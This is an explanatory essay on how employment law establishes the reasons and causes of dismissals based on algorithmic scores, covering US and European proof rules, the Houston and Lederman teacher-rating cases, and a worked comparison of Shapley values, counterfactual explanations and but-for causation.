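# Can an algorithm's reasons be proved in an employment dispute?

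## What counts as a reason, and as a cause, in employment law

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor and judge work. Much of it relies on scoring systems, which turn data about a worker or applicant into a number, rank or flag that an employer uses in a decision. Employers use these systems to sift applications, rank staff before layoffs and identify people suspected of fraud or poor performance. Some people with low scores lose their jobs or are not hired, and some of them go to court to ask why. Courts had ways to establish why a manager dismissed someone long before scoring systems existed. Much of the argument about algorithmic reasons is about how well those methods work when an employer has relied on a score.

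### From data to dismissal

An imaginary call centre records each agent's logged hours, calls per hour and customer complaints, which are called features. The scoring system combines these features into a score out of 100, using a formula that somebody wrote by hand or that a computer fitted to the records of past employees. The software flags every agent who scores below a cut-off that somebody has chosen, say 40. The flags go to a manager, who may spend an hour on each agent's record or may approve thirty names in a morning. Human resources then sends a letter giving "performance" as the reason.

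Information is lost along the way. The manager sees a score of 37 but perhaps not the complaints that lowered it, and the agent sees the word "performance" but not the score. People, often in different firms, also made choices at every stage. A vendor picked the features, an executive set the cut-off, and a manager signed the dismissal. If the agent asks why she lost her job, each of them could honestly give a different answer.

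"Why" has three senses here, which is part of the trouble. The agent may want to know what caused the output, meaning which data and which formula produced a 37. She may want to know what moved the manager to make the decision. Or she may want to know whether the facts justify dismissing her, whatever anyone had in mind at the time.

The reason an employer gives for firing someone can differ from the cause of the firing, even in a dispute that involves very little technology. In the Supreme Court case *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), a toilet seat manufacturer said it had fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor with 40 years' service, for keeping inaccurate attendance records. Most of the supposed errors were entries of "7 a.m." for people on the 7 a.m. shift, who in the company's view could not have reached their workstations by then. Reeves and another supervisor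 testified that the automated timeclock often failed to scan timecards and left the arrival time blank, so they checked who was at work and wrote in "7 a.m." by hand.

On that account, a scanning fault caused the output. The parties disputed whether the managers were motivated by the records or by Reeves's age. Falsifying pay records would justify dismissing a supervisor. The company's president testified that Reeves had falsified the records, but the company offered evidence only that they were inaccurate.

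### When an employer needs a reason at all

In most of the United States, employment is at will, which means either side may end the job at any time, for a good reason, a bad one or none. But Montana requires good cause after a probationary period, as do many union contracts and public-sector tenure rules. A few states, including Minnesota, require the employer to state the true reason if the worker asks in writing. Where no exception applies, a private employer can fire the call-centre agent over a score of 37 that came from a software bug, and the bug alone gives her no claim.

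Congress has forbidden employers to discriminate for particular reasons. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court explained in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) that Title VII does not protect, for example, a woman whose employer fires her for lateness, incompetence or supporting the wrong sports team, provided the employer would not have tolerated the same thing in a man.

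In a British unfair dismissal claim, the tribunal first establishes what caused the employer to dismiss and then considers whether that justified the dismissal. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employee can bring such a claim after two years' service, a threshold due to fall to six months in January 2027. The employer must show what its reason was and that it falls into one of five categories: capability or qualifications, conduct, redundancy, a legal bar on continuing the work, or "some other substantial reason". In *Abernethy v Mott, Hay and Anderson* (1974), the Court of Appeal described the reason for a dismissal as the set of facts known to the employer, or beliefs it holds, that cause it to dismiss. If the employer shows a reason of the required kind, the tribunal decides whether it acted reasonably in treating that reason as sufficient for dismissal.

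Other European countries also require employers to justify dismissals. Outside small workplaces, a German employer must show grounds relating to the worker's person or conduct, or urgent business needs, and must prove the facts behind them. A French employer needs a "real and serious" cause and must state it in the dismissal letter, which limits what the employer can later argue in court. An employer who knows only that the worker's score was low would struggle to meet these requirements. An American employer in the same position is at risk only once the worker has raised a suspicion that the hidden reason was unlawful.

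### The American order of proof

American judges let workers prove an employer's motive by inference because, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Reeves*, there is rarely "eyewitness" testimony to the employer's mental processes. The usual steps for doing this come from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), and the Supreme Court spelled out the employer's part in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). These steps apply to claims of disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait.

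The worker first presents a prima facie case, a modest showing that makes discrimination a fair inference. Reeves showed that he was over 40 and qualified for the job, and that the company had fired him and then hired three people in their thirties, one after another, to replace him. Facts like these rule out the most common innocent explanations. They also create a presumption of discrimination, so an employer who offers nothing in reply loses.

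The employer must then produce a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason, but it does not have to prove that reason. In *Burdine*, a Texas state agency had dismissed a woman and two colleagues in a reorganisation and kept a man. Its director testified that the three dismissed employees did not work well together. The appeals court thought the agency should have to prove its reason and also prove that the man was better qualified, because an employer who only has to state a reason can invent one.

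The Supreme Court disagreed, and held that an employer need not prove that the stated reason actually motivated it. But the reason must be "clear and reasonably specific" and sufficient to support a judgment in the employer's favour. The employer must also present it through admissible evidence, and a lawyer's argument is not enough. The Court thought these requirements, together with the worker's right to obtain documents and testimony before trial, gave enough protection against invented reasons.

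A bare score, such as "her score was 37", looks too weak to meet the requirement of a specific reason. According to *Burdine*, that requirement exists to give the worker a full and fair opportunity to show that the reason is false, and nobody can rebut a number without knowing what went into it. In *Chapman v. AI Transport* (2000), which did not involve artificial intelligence, a federal appeals court said that an employer who rejects an applicant because "I did not like his appearance" may not have said enough, but one who adds that his hair was uncombed has. A 37 alone resembles the first explanation, and a 37 with the complaints listed beside it resembles the second. Still, an employer could reply that it dismissed everyone below 40, which is specific and easy to check. The outcome may depend on whether a judge treats the cut-off or whatever lay behind the score as the reason.

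Once the employer gives a reason, the presumption disappears and the worker must prove pretext, meaning that the stated reason was not the real one. The burden of proof stays with the worker throughout, so she loses if the evidence falls short. She can try to prove pretext with evidence that a discriminatory reason more likely motivated the employer, or that the employer's explanation is not believable.

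Under *Burdine*, an employer is not liable merely for misjudging people's merits, although the misjudgment may be evidence of pretext. Many lower courts go further and hold that a manager who honestly believed a mistaken reason was not using it as a pretext. This is a serious obstacle for someone whom an algorithm has scored wrongly. If she proves the error, she has shown what caused the output but nothing yet about the manager who trusted it. However, an employer can sometimes be liable when a manager relies on a tainted source.

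### When jurors disbelieve the employer

Reeves persuaded a jury that the company's explanation was false. The appeals court accepted that jurors could reasonably have reached that conclusion, but threw out the verdict because it required separate and sufficient evidence that age had been the motive. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, relying on *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), under which jurors who reject the employer's reason may find discrimination but do not have to.

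The Court gave two grounds for allowing the inference. First, jurors in employment cases, as in other cases, may treat a party's dishonesty about an important fact as evidence of guilt. Second, the employer is in the best position to say what its reason was, so once jurors reject its stated reason, discrimination may well be the most likely remaining explanation.

The inference has limits, because people lie at work for many reasons. If the record shows conclusively that the employer was covering up something other than discrimination, such as a favour to a friend, the worker loses despite the lie. The worker can also lose if they raise only weak doubts about the stated reason and there is plenty of independent evidence that nobody discriminated. Neither limit came close to applying to Reeves. He also had testimony that Powe Chesnut, the manager who had ordered the audit of his records, once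 told him he was so old he must have come over on the Mayflower.

### Has the Supreme Court changed the order?

As of December 2026, the Supreme Court has not changed the basic steps for proving discrimination, though it has been asked to. The closest it has come is *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that a state agency had passed her over for a lesbian colleague and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Because she belonged to a majority group, the lower courts had required her to show extra "background circumstances". The justices unanimously rejected that requirement, so the first step is now the same for all workers.

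The Court left the rest of the *McDonnell Douglas* framework alone. Its opinion says that the Court would "assume without deciding" that the framework applies at summary judgment, as quoted in the law firm Constangy's *Justice Thomas continues to ask litigants to challenge McDonnell Douglas standard*. Summary judgment is a ruling before trial that no reasonable jury could find for the other side, and the framework has most of its effect at that stage. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would stop using it there altogether, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *SCOTUS rejects heightened burden for reverse discrimination claims* explains. But in January 2026 the Court declined without comment to hear *Licinio v. New York*, which asked it to do so, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026).

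Lower courts are dissatisfied with the test but mostly still follow it. When Holloway, a worker Procter & Gamble had fired, asked the Fifth Circuit to abandon it, the judges replied that their court's earlier decisions bound them "however convincing" the call might be. Two of three appeals judges who turned down such a request wrote separately that they would welcome a better case for dropping the test, according to The Employer Handbook's *Two Judges Just Volunteered to Kill a 50-Year-Old Discrimination Standard* (2026).

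Some courts already let workers avoid the pretext framework. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit faulted a trial judge for confusing pretext with the "convincing mosaic" approach, the National Law Review reports. Under that approach, a worker may offer any mix of circumstantial evidence from which a jury could infer discrimination. The law review essay *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that if the pretext framework were abandoned entirely, judges would end far fewer cases at summary judgment, and more would settle or go to trial. That would help workers who can point to odd patterns in a score but cannot yet disprove the employer's explanation of it.

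### But-for causes and motivating factors

Pretext is about which reason was real. A worker also has to show how much the forbidden reason mattered, and American law has two standards for that.

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. The Supreme Court's test in *Bostock* is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Its example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. The crash would not have happened if either driver had avoided their mistake, so each mistake is a but-for cause. A but-for cause therefore need not be the only cause or even the main one. If an employer fires every woman it finds to be a Yankees fan but keeps the men who are, both sex and being a Yankees fan are but-for causes of each firing.

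The but-for test gives odd results when two causes would each have been enough alone. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, removing one changes nothing, so neither counts as a but-for cause. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has an exception for such cases. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court mentions the exception and a standard reference work's remark that cases invoking it are rare.

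A motivating factor is one that played a part in a decision, even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Suppose someone leaves a party early because she is tired and because her former boss has just walked in. If she was tired enough to go home anyway, her former boss's arrival was a motivating factor but not a but-for cause. Congress added this easier standard to Title VII in 1991 for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable, but the court cannot award damages or order reinstatement. It can only declare the violation, order the employer to stop and award legal fees.

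Age discrimination claims require but-for causation under *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009). So do claims that an employer retaliated against someone for complaining of discrimination, which was the issue in *Nassar*. In that case, a doctor of Middle Eastern descent who had a job offer from a hospital resigned from a university post with a letter accusing a superior of bias. Gregory Fitz, the department head, resented the letter and objected to the job offer, which the hospital then withdrew. Fitz cited an agreement that reserved such hospital posts for university faculty.

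Jurors could easily believe that Fitz wanted to retaliate, and under the motivating-factor standard that would have been enough. Under the but-for standard, they also had to decide whether Fitz would have objected anyway because of the agreement. The Supreme Court required the but-for standard by five votes to four and set aside the doctor's win.

### Disparate impact

Workers can also sue without alleging any motive by claiming disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. In the founding case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing marks on general tests. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not connect them to job performance. Under Title VII, the worker must now identify a particular practice and show that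 it causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the worker can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The age statute also allows such claims but gives employers an easier defence.

Disparate impact theory works rather well for scoring systems, because workers can use figures on who falls below the cut-off instead of evidence about anyone's state of mind. But it depends on a pattern across a group, so it may not help a single agent with one strange score. In April 2025 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to make enforcement under this theory a low priority, though the order did not change the statute and workers can still bring their own suits.

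### Motives and cross-examination

Disparate treatment has to be intentional, and a scoring system has no intentions in the sense judges mean. So the worker must connect the score to a person who chose the features knowing whom they would hurt, or who set the cut-off, or who signed off on the decision. In *Reeves* the company's president formally signed off, but a witness said that her husband, Chesnut, had "absolute power" there. Chesnut could take the stand, and under cross-examination he conceded that the timeclock sometimes malfunctioned. He also admitted that he had recommended putting Reeves on probation, after testifying earlier that he had not.

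Nobody can cross-examine a scoring system, but an engineer can rerun it, which makes it easier to test in that respect than a person's decision. The Federalist Society's *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) summarises Justice Ginsburg's objection, in dissent, that the but-for test makes judges decide what would have happened had the employer's thoughts been different. Nobody can rerun Fitz's decision without the resentment, but someone with access to a scoring system can change one feature, leave the others alone and see whether the score crosses the cut-off. This is very close to the procedure in *Bostock*. However, the rerun explains only the system's output. It doesn't show what the manager would have done with a different score, or what the manager intended. European equality law can instead shift the burden of proof to an employer whose system is opaque.

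The inference that saved Reeves's verdict is also weaker here. It assumes that an employer who gives a false reason is hiding something, and that the employer knows its own reason better than anyone. Both assumptions may fail when a manager repeats a post-hoc explanation, one produced after the result by a separate method or by the model itself when asked. Such an explanation can sound plausible without matching what produced the score, so the manager may be wrong without lying, and may know no more about the score than the worker does. Jurors who found the explanation false would have found a fault in software, and it is hard to say how much that should count as evidence of what a person wanted.

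## The Houston teachers: a score that nobody could check

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district appraised its teachers partly on scores that a private company calculated, and it pushed out some of those who scored badly. The company would not tell anyone, including the district, exactly how it calculated them. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and nine teachers sued the district in 2014.

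The teachers did not have to allege discrimination. Because a school district is part of government, they could rely on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal district court in Texas rejected three of their claims before trial but let them proceed with a fourth, that teachers had no way to check their own scores.

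### From test results to a rating

A value-added score estimates, from standardised test results, how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress. Houston bought its scores from the software company SAS, which sells the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS). In a white paper on its general methods, SAS explains that it can put results from different years on a common scale, based on where each pupil stands among all pupils in the state. A pupil who keeps the same place from one year to the next has a gain of zero, which counts as normal growth.

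For subjects with a test every year, SAS then splits each result into parts. Suppose Teacher A taught a child maths in third grade, Teacher C in fourth and Teacher E in fifth. In simplified form, the model is:

*fifth-grade result = average result + effect of A + effect of C + effect of E + unexplained remainder*

The software estimates all the teachers' effects together, using all their pupils' results over several years. If two teachers shared a pupil, it weights each teacher's effect by their share of the instruction. SAS also treats every teacher as average until enough data suggests otherwise, which protects teachers with few pupils from extreme scores.

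To produce Houston's ratings, SAS then compared the growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. If a teacher's pupils fell 3 points short of the average and the standard error was 1.51, the result would be −1.99 and the rating "below". With a standard error of 1.49, the result would be −2.01 and the rating "well below". Jesse Rothstein, an economist who gave expert evidence for the teachers, wrote that there was no meaningful difference between two such scores.

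### What the district did with the scores

From 2012 to 2014, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district also added "insufficient student academic growth as reflected by value-added data" to its grounds for not renewing a contract. It set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and defined "ineffective" by their EVAAS scores. Principals' appraisals depended partly on progress towards that goal. The district reported "exiting" 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of ineffective teachers in three successive years.

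The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone over a score alone. But the union's president identified twelve members whose contracts the district had moved to end over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or accepted reassignment before any formal hearing. The district confirmed that it had sent four teachers letters citing their value-added scores as grounds for termination. It also approved severance packages for dozens of others it had proposed to remove for poor performance and a lack of pupil progress.

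The district also argued that a hearing officer was free to ignore the score. The judge, Stephen Smith, answered that this "beggars belief", given the district's targets and its written policy. He inferred the score's influence from the employer's instructions to managers on how to use it, and workers elsewhere could look for similar evidence. Because the teachers wanted an order stopping the practice rather than damages, they had to show only a realistic threat to their jobs, not that a score was the but-for cause of any particular dismissal.

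### Why a description was not enough

Due process protects a job only if the worker has a legal claim to keep it, which lawyers call a property interest. Some Houston teachers had continuing contracts that the district could end only for good cause, and others had a claim to their jobs until their fixed terms ended. Earlier court decisions in that part of the country entitled such teachers to hear the reason for a dismissal in enough detail that they could show any error in it.

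Houston could not give that much detail. SAS treated its source code and other parts of its method as trade secrets. The district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to, and it conceded that teachers could not recompute them. Rothstein could not reproduce the scores either, though he had much better access to the code than any teacher would get. To recompute a score, a teacher would have needed the company's detailed rules and the test results of everyone in the comparison, as well as the general equations in SAS's white paper.

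A mistake in one teacher's data could also distort other teachers' scores. In the example above, suppose someone enters third-grade results that are too low. Teacher A's estimate falls, and Teacher C, who taught the same children next, looks better than she should because they seem to have caught up in her class. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the district had warned teachers that correcting one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and that the rerun could change every other teacher's report.

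The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others. He did not ask how large the knock-on changes would be. Most might be tiny, but SAS calculated scores to two decimal places, and a hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating.

The judge relied mainly on a case about drug tests, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). The aviation agency had dismissed two air traffic controllers after a private laboratory reported cocaine in their urine. The controllers asked to have the samples retested, but the laboratory had disposed of them. The agency pointed out that the controllers knew the general testing methods and could cross-examine the laboratory's director. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the controllers should have been able to run their own tests. The laboratory might have mixed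 up or damaged the samples, and questions about its methods were unlikely to reveal that.

Houston's teachers had received similar material: an overview of value-added measurement, a general account of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. A teacher might notice a pupil on the list whom she had never taught. But a general account of the method is the same whether a score is right or wrong, so it cannot reveal a mistyped result or a bug. Someone has to redo the calculation to find those errors, which is a different demand from asking for an explanation and in some ways harder to meet.

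The demand is also narrow, because the judge used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had followed its own method correctly, with the right data and working software. A teacher who recomputed her score and got the same number would know what had caused the output, but not whether the number measured good teaching.

The district objected that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed, and said the proper remedy was to overturn the policy without disclosing the secrets. A public employer could therefore buy a secret score, but could not end protected contracts because of it. Under European law, a court or regulator can instead weigh a trade secret against a person's right to information.

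*Banks* leaves open how much checking is enough. In *Grimsrud v. Department of Transportation* (2018), the Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case of Justin Grimsrud, another air traffic control specialist who had lost his job over a drug test. Two laboratories had tested separate bottles of his sample, and both had found cocaine. He wanted further tests, including one to establish whether the urine was his. Judge Lourie, joined by one colleague, wrote that "due process does not require unlimited testing" and that Grimsrud had been able to challenge the evidence at his hearing. Judge Newman dissented because she thought Grimsrud should have had access to the only evidence against him.

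An employer could use Lourie's reasoning to argue that a worker need not see the code if an independent auditor reruns the calculation. A rerun might catch a software fault, but it would not help a teacher whose file contained another class's results, because running the same file again would repeat the mistake.

### The claims that failed

The teachers also argued that the scores were too poor a measure to use. They said EVAAS scores were biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, varied widely from year to year and often conflicted with other measures of good teaching. The constitutional test for such a claim is very easy for a government to pass, because it requires only that a policymaker could rationally think the scores would help to put effective teachers in classrooms. Rothstein had conceded that there was fairly good evidence that EVAAS scores correlated with teachers'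 effects on test results, and the judge held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

He drew on rulings from other states. One Tennessee court gave examples of measures that would be irrational, such as rating a teacher by the test scores of pupils in Arizona or by the local baseball team's season. Another had accepted ratings with a 68% confidence level, reasoning that a civil trial requires only 51% certainty. This is a bad argument because a confidence level describes how often a statistical method succeeds over many uses, not the probability that one teacher's rating is right.

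The claim that the system was too vague failed because teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs and knew roughly what it measured. The judge said that a rule can be unfair or prone to error without being vague.

The last claim concerned equal protection, the constitutional limit on treating similar people differently. The teachers said the district made supervisors adjust their classroom observation ratings to match the EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and the judge found enough evidence on both sides for a real dispute. But he did not see how matching the ratings sorted teachers into classes, and he had already found the scores rational. The allegation still matters for proof because, if it was true, the ratings were not independent evidence for the scores, though they would have looked like it.

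### The settlement and the current system

The parties settled in October 2017, before the due process claim reached trial, so no court made a final finding that Houston had violated anyone's rights. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, by the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to terminate a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them. This promise covers only terminations. The district also agreed to set up a panel to advise on appraisals. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. Texas still used SAS growth models in 2024 to check data from districts' own systems for rating teachers, according to SAS's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2024).

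Houston went back to ranking teachers on test results, but with a published formula. In its guidebook for 2025–26, the Houston Independent School District (2025) bases 35 of 100 points on pupils' results and lets teachers review their class lists. In many subjects, for example, a teacher earns between 2 and 10 points for the share of her pupils who make at least 60% of a year's growth by midyear. She can work out that share herself, but the points depend on her percentile among other teachers, which she cannot calculate without their results, even though the formula is public.

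### A rating that made no sense

Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher in Great Neck, New York, challenged her score without recomputing it. In 2012–13 the state gave her 14 out of 20 points for her pupils' growth and rated her "Effective". The next year it gave her 1 point and rated her "Ineffective", although her pupils' results had not changed much. The share who met the state standard went from 68.75% to 61.1% in English and from 68.75% to 72.2% in maths. The state average was 31%.

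In *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), the state answered that Lederman had confused achievement with growth. Of her 32 pupils, 26 had done less well than similar pupils elsewhere. The distinction between achievement and growth is reasonable, but it works badly for children who are already near the top. One pupil answered 64 questions correctly and two incorrectly, and earned Lederman a growth score of 27 out of 100 because the model had predicted an even better result.

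Justice Roger McDonough had to decide whether the rating was arbitrary and capricious, meaning that it lacked a sound basis in reason or regard for the facts. He found that Lederman had met her burden of proving that it was. He cited evidence of bias against teachers of very strong or very weak pupils, her small class with its many high performers, and the difficulty such pupils have in showing growth. The state had also failed to explain the fall from 14 to 1. "Most tellingly", in his view, the state had decided in advance that 7% of teachers would be "Ineffective", whether pupils across the state improved or declined.

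That last ground is weaker than he suggests. New York defined "Ineffective" by comparison with the state average, and any ranking puts somebody at the bottom. Houston's current system also aims to place 3% of teachers in its lowest category. The unexplained drop is more useful to other workers, because two years of scores are enough to show one. That argument would not help someone whose score was wrong in the same way every year.

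Rothstein and Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, another critic of value-added scores, gave evidence in both cases. Much the same criticisms failed in Houston, where the judge asked whether a rational policymaker could adopt the system, but succeeded in New York, where McDonough asked whether one teacher's score made sense. McDonough set aside only Lederman's rating and declined to rule on the wider system because the state had since changed its rules. Education Week (2016) wrote that the decision "isn't all that far reaching", although it was apparently the first of its kind. Lederman had not lost her job or any pay, and her rating returned to "Effective" the following year.

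### Public employers only

Both cases were against government bodies. Lederman challenged a state agency's decision, and the Fourteenth Amendment restricts states and local governments, not private companies. Even a public employee needs a property interest, which at-will employees usually lack. A private employer could buy the same secret scores, use them to dismiss people, and have no constitutional duty to make the calculation checkable. The dismissed employees would generally need another claim, such as discrimination, and would have to prove it. They could request the data and code as evidence in the lawsuit, but they would have to sue before knowing whether the score was wrong.

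## One dismissal in numbers: feature weights against legal causation

Suppose a dismissed worker sues and obtains the formula behind her score, the data, and permission to rerun them, all of which the Houston teachers lacked. She still has to show which fact about her caused her dismissal. Engineers often explain a score by dividing it among the features that went into it, while American judges usually ask what would have happened without one of those features. An invented dismissal with two features shows where the two approaches give different answers.

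### Nina's two flags

Nina answers customer calls for a private company. Its scoring system starts every worker at 60 points each quarter and deducts points for two flags. Flag A, for low activity, means fewer than 400 logged hours in the 13 weeks. Flag C means more than five customer complaints. The company dismisses anyone who scores below 50. In the formulas below, A and C equal 1 if the worker has the flag and 0 if not.

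Nina normally works 40 hours a week, but she spent four weeks of the quarter on medical leave and logged only 360 hours. Seven customers also complained about her, so she has both flags. If her leave qualifies under the federal Family and Medical Leave Act, the company may not count it against her, but it may dismiss her over the complaints.

The table gives three formulas, or models, that the company might be using, with the score for each combination of flags.

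| Model | Formula | Neither flag | A only | C only | Both (Nina) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 60 − 8A − 6C | 60 | 52 | 54 | 46 |
| Lopsided | 60 − 12A − 2C | 60 | 48 | 58 | 46 |
| Either-flag | 60, minus 20 if A or C is present | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

### Dividing up the score

The usual way to compute feature weights comes from cooperative game theory, which includes methods for dividing a joint cost or gain. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the total changes when that player is added, taken over every order in which the players could be added one at a time. Engineers treat the features as the players and the score as the total.

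The calculation needs a starting point, and an obvious one is a worker with neither flag, who scores 60. In the balanced model, adding flag A first lowers the score from 60 to 52, and adding flag C then lowers it to 46. In the other order, the score falls from 60 to 54 and then to 46. Flag A lowers the score by 8 points and flag C by 6 in either order, so their weights are −8 and −6.

The general formula for the weight of feature *i* is:

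φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the score of a worker who has Nina's values for the features in *S* and the comparison worker's values for the rest. The last bracket is therefore the change in score from adding feature *i*, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before it. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula for flag A shrinks to:

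weight of A = ½ × [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(C)]

The number of sets doubles with every extra feature and passes half a million at 20 features, so software usually estimates the weights from a sample. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a widely used method of this kind, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It also gave a reason to prefer Shapley values by proving that they are the only weights of this additive kind that meet three conditions together. The weights must add up to the gap between the starting point and the actual score, as −8 and −6 do here. An absent feature must get no weight. If engineers change a model so that a feature contributes more, that feature's weight must not fall.

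These are sensible conditions, but none of them involves a cut-off, and Nina lost her job by falling below one.

### Finding the smallest change that saves the job

Counterfactual explanations do take the cut-off into account. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, set out the calculation as a search:

find the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

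Here *x* is the person's real data, *x′* is an altered version, *f* is the system that turns data into an outcome, and *y′* is the outcome the person wanted. The function *d* measures how far *x′* is from *x*. Yacoby and colleagues studied how judges respond to such explanations, using a criminal risk assessment with only nine inputs. They checked every combination of inputs and kept those that were internally consistent, differed from the real defendant in one respect and changed the recommendation.

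For Nina, this means switching off one flag at a time. In the balanced model, she would have scored 54 and kept her job with normal activity, or scored 52 and kept it with fewer complaints. Both explanations are true, so the company could give her only the one about complaints without saying anything false. Whoever designs the distance measure decides which change counts as smaller. Nina was 40 hours short and two complaints over the limit, and there is no mathematical way to decide how many hours are equivalent to one complaint.

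The but-for test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* is similar, but a court does not need to look for the smallest change. The worker says which factor was unlawful, and the court asks whether she would have kept her job without it.

### Three models and the but-for test

In the balanced model, removing either flag saves Nina's job, so both are but-for causes. Their different weights, −8 and −6, don't matter because the test does not rank causes. The company cannot defend itself by pointing out that the complaints were real and also necessary for the dismissal.

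In the lopsided model, removing flag A lifts the score to 58, but removing flag C lifts it only to 48, which is still below the cut-off. The complaints, with a weight of −2, are therefore not a but-for cause. A feature with a small weight can still be a but-for cause if the worker's score is close to the cut-off. If the formula were 60 − 9A − 2C, Nina would score 49, and removing the complaints would bring her to 51, above the cut-off. The complaints would then be a but-for cause, even though their weight would still be −2.

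The either-flag model is a harder case. Whichever flag comes first in the order takes off 20 points and the other takes off nothing, so each gets an average weight of −10. Removing only flag A or only flag C leaves the score at 40, so neither passes a simple but-for test, although Nina would have scored 60 with neither flag. A search for counterfactual explanations that allows only one change would find none.

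Judges faced this problem long before scoring systems. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse put Ann Hopkins's candidacy for partner on hold, partly because of genuine complaints about her interpersonal skills and partly because of remarks that reflected sex stereotypes. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), Justice Brennan, writing for four justices, imagined two forces moving an object that either force would have moved alone. He rejected the strict but-for view, under which neither force caused the movement.

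His solution was to divide the burden of proof. Once a worker showed that her sex had helped motivate the decision, the employer could avoid liability only by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Since 1991, that proof has limited what the worker can win but no longer clears the employer of liability.

A stored scoring system can make this proof much easier for the employer. Hopkins's firm had to persuade a judge about what its partners would have done. If a company used the either-flag model and flag A stood for something Title VII forbids, an engineer could rerun the score without the flag and get 40 again. With the balanced model, the rerun would give 54, which would damage the company's case.

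Workers are worse off where they must prove but-for causation themselves, as in age and retaliation claims. The rule has dismayed many scholars, according to Eisenstadt's *Causation in Context*. In *Comcast* (2020), a unanimous Supreme Court also applied it to race claims under the Civil Rights Act of 1866, according to the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*. Suppose flag A recorded that a worker had complained of discrimination. With the either-flag model, a company could retaliate and still win if the worker also had too many customer complaints, unless the judge applied tort law's rare exception for two causes that were each sufficient. Appeals courts disagree about which causation standard applies to dismissals over medical leave.

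### Could a better weight solve the problem?

Explaining the decision, which is what Nina cares about, instead of the score does not solve the problem. Shapley values can divide up the decision too, if dismissal counts as 1 and keeping the job as 0. In the balanced model, the first flag added changes nothing and the second brings about the dismissal, so each flag gets a weight of ½. In the either-flag model, the first flag brings about the dismissal and the second adds nothing, so each again gets ½. The weights are identical, even though removing one flag would save Nina's job only in the balanced model.

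The weights don't show the difference between a necessary condition and a sufficient one. Each flag is necessary but not sufficient for dismissal in the balanced model, and sufficient but not necessary in the either-flag model. The but-for test tests only for necessity. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) offers a general framework for handling both in explanations of software, but *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) observes that few researchers had explored how the two relate to Shapley values.

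The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a measure that does separate the two models. In his example, a forest fire starts after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, either of which would have been enough. He counts the match as a cause because the fire would have depended on it if the lightning had not struck. He grades a factor's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that factor.

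In the balanced model, the dismissal already depends on each flag, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In the either-flag model, the dismissal depends on one flag only once the other is gone, so N is 1 and each has a responsibility of ½. In the lopsided model, flag A has a responsibility of 1 and the complaints have none, because they never change whether Nina keeps her job. Halpern's measure fits her case better than Shapley values do, but employment discrimination law has not adopted it.

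People's intuitions about credit may be closer to Shapley values than to the but-for test. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide credit among three men whose joint earnings depended on the highest score any of them got on a set of questions. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so together they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with rival methods. The but-for test would give no credit to the man who got 4 right, because the others would still have earned $5 without him.

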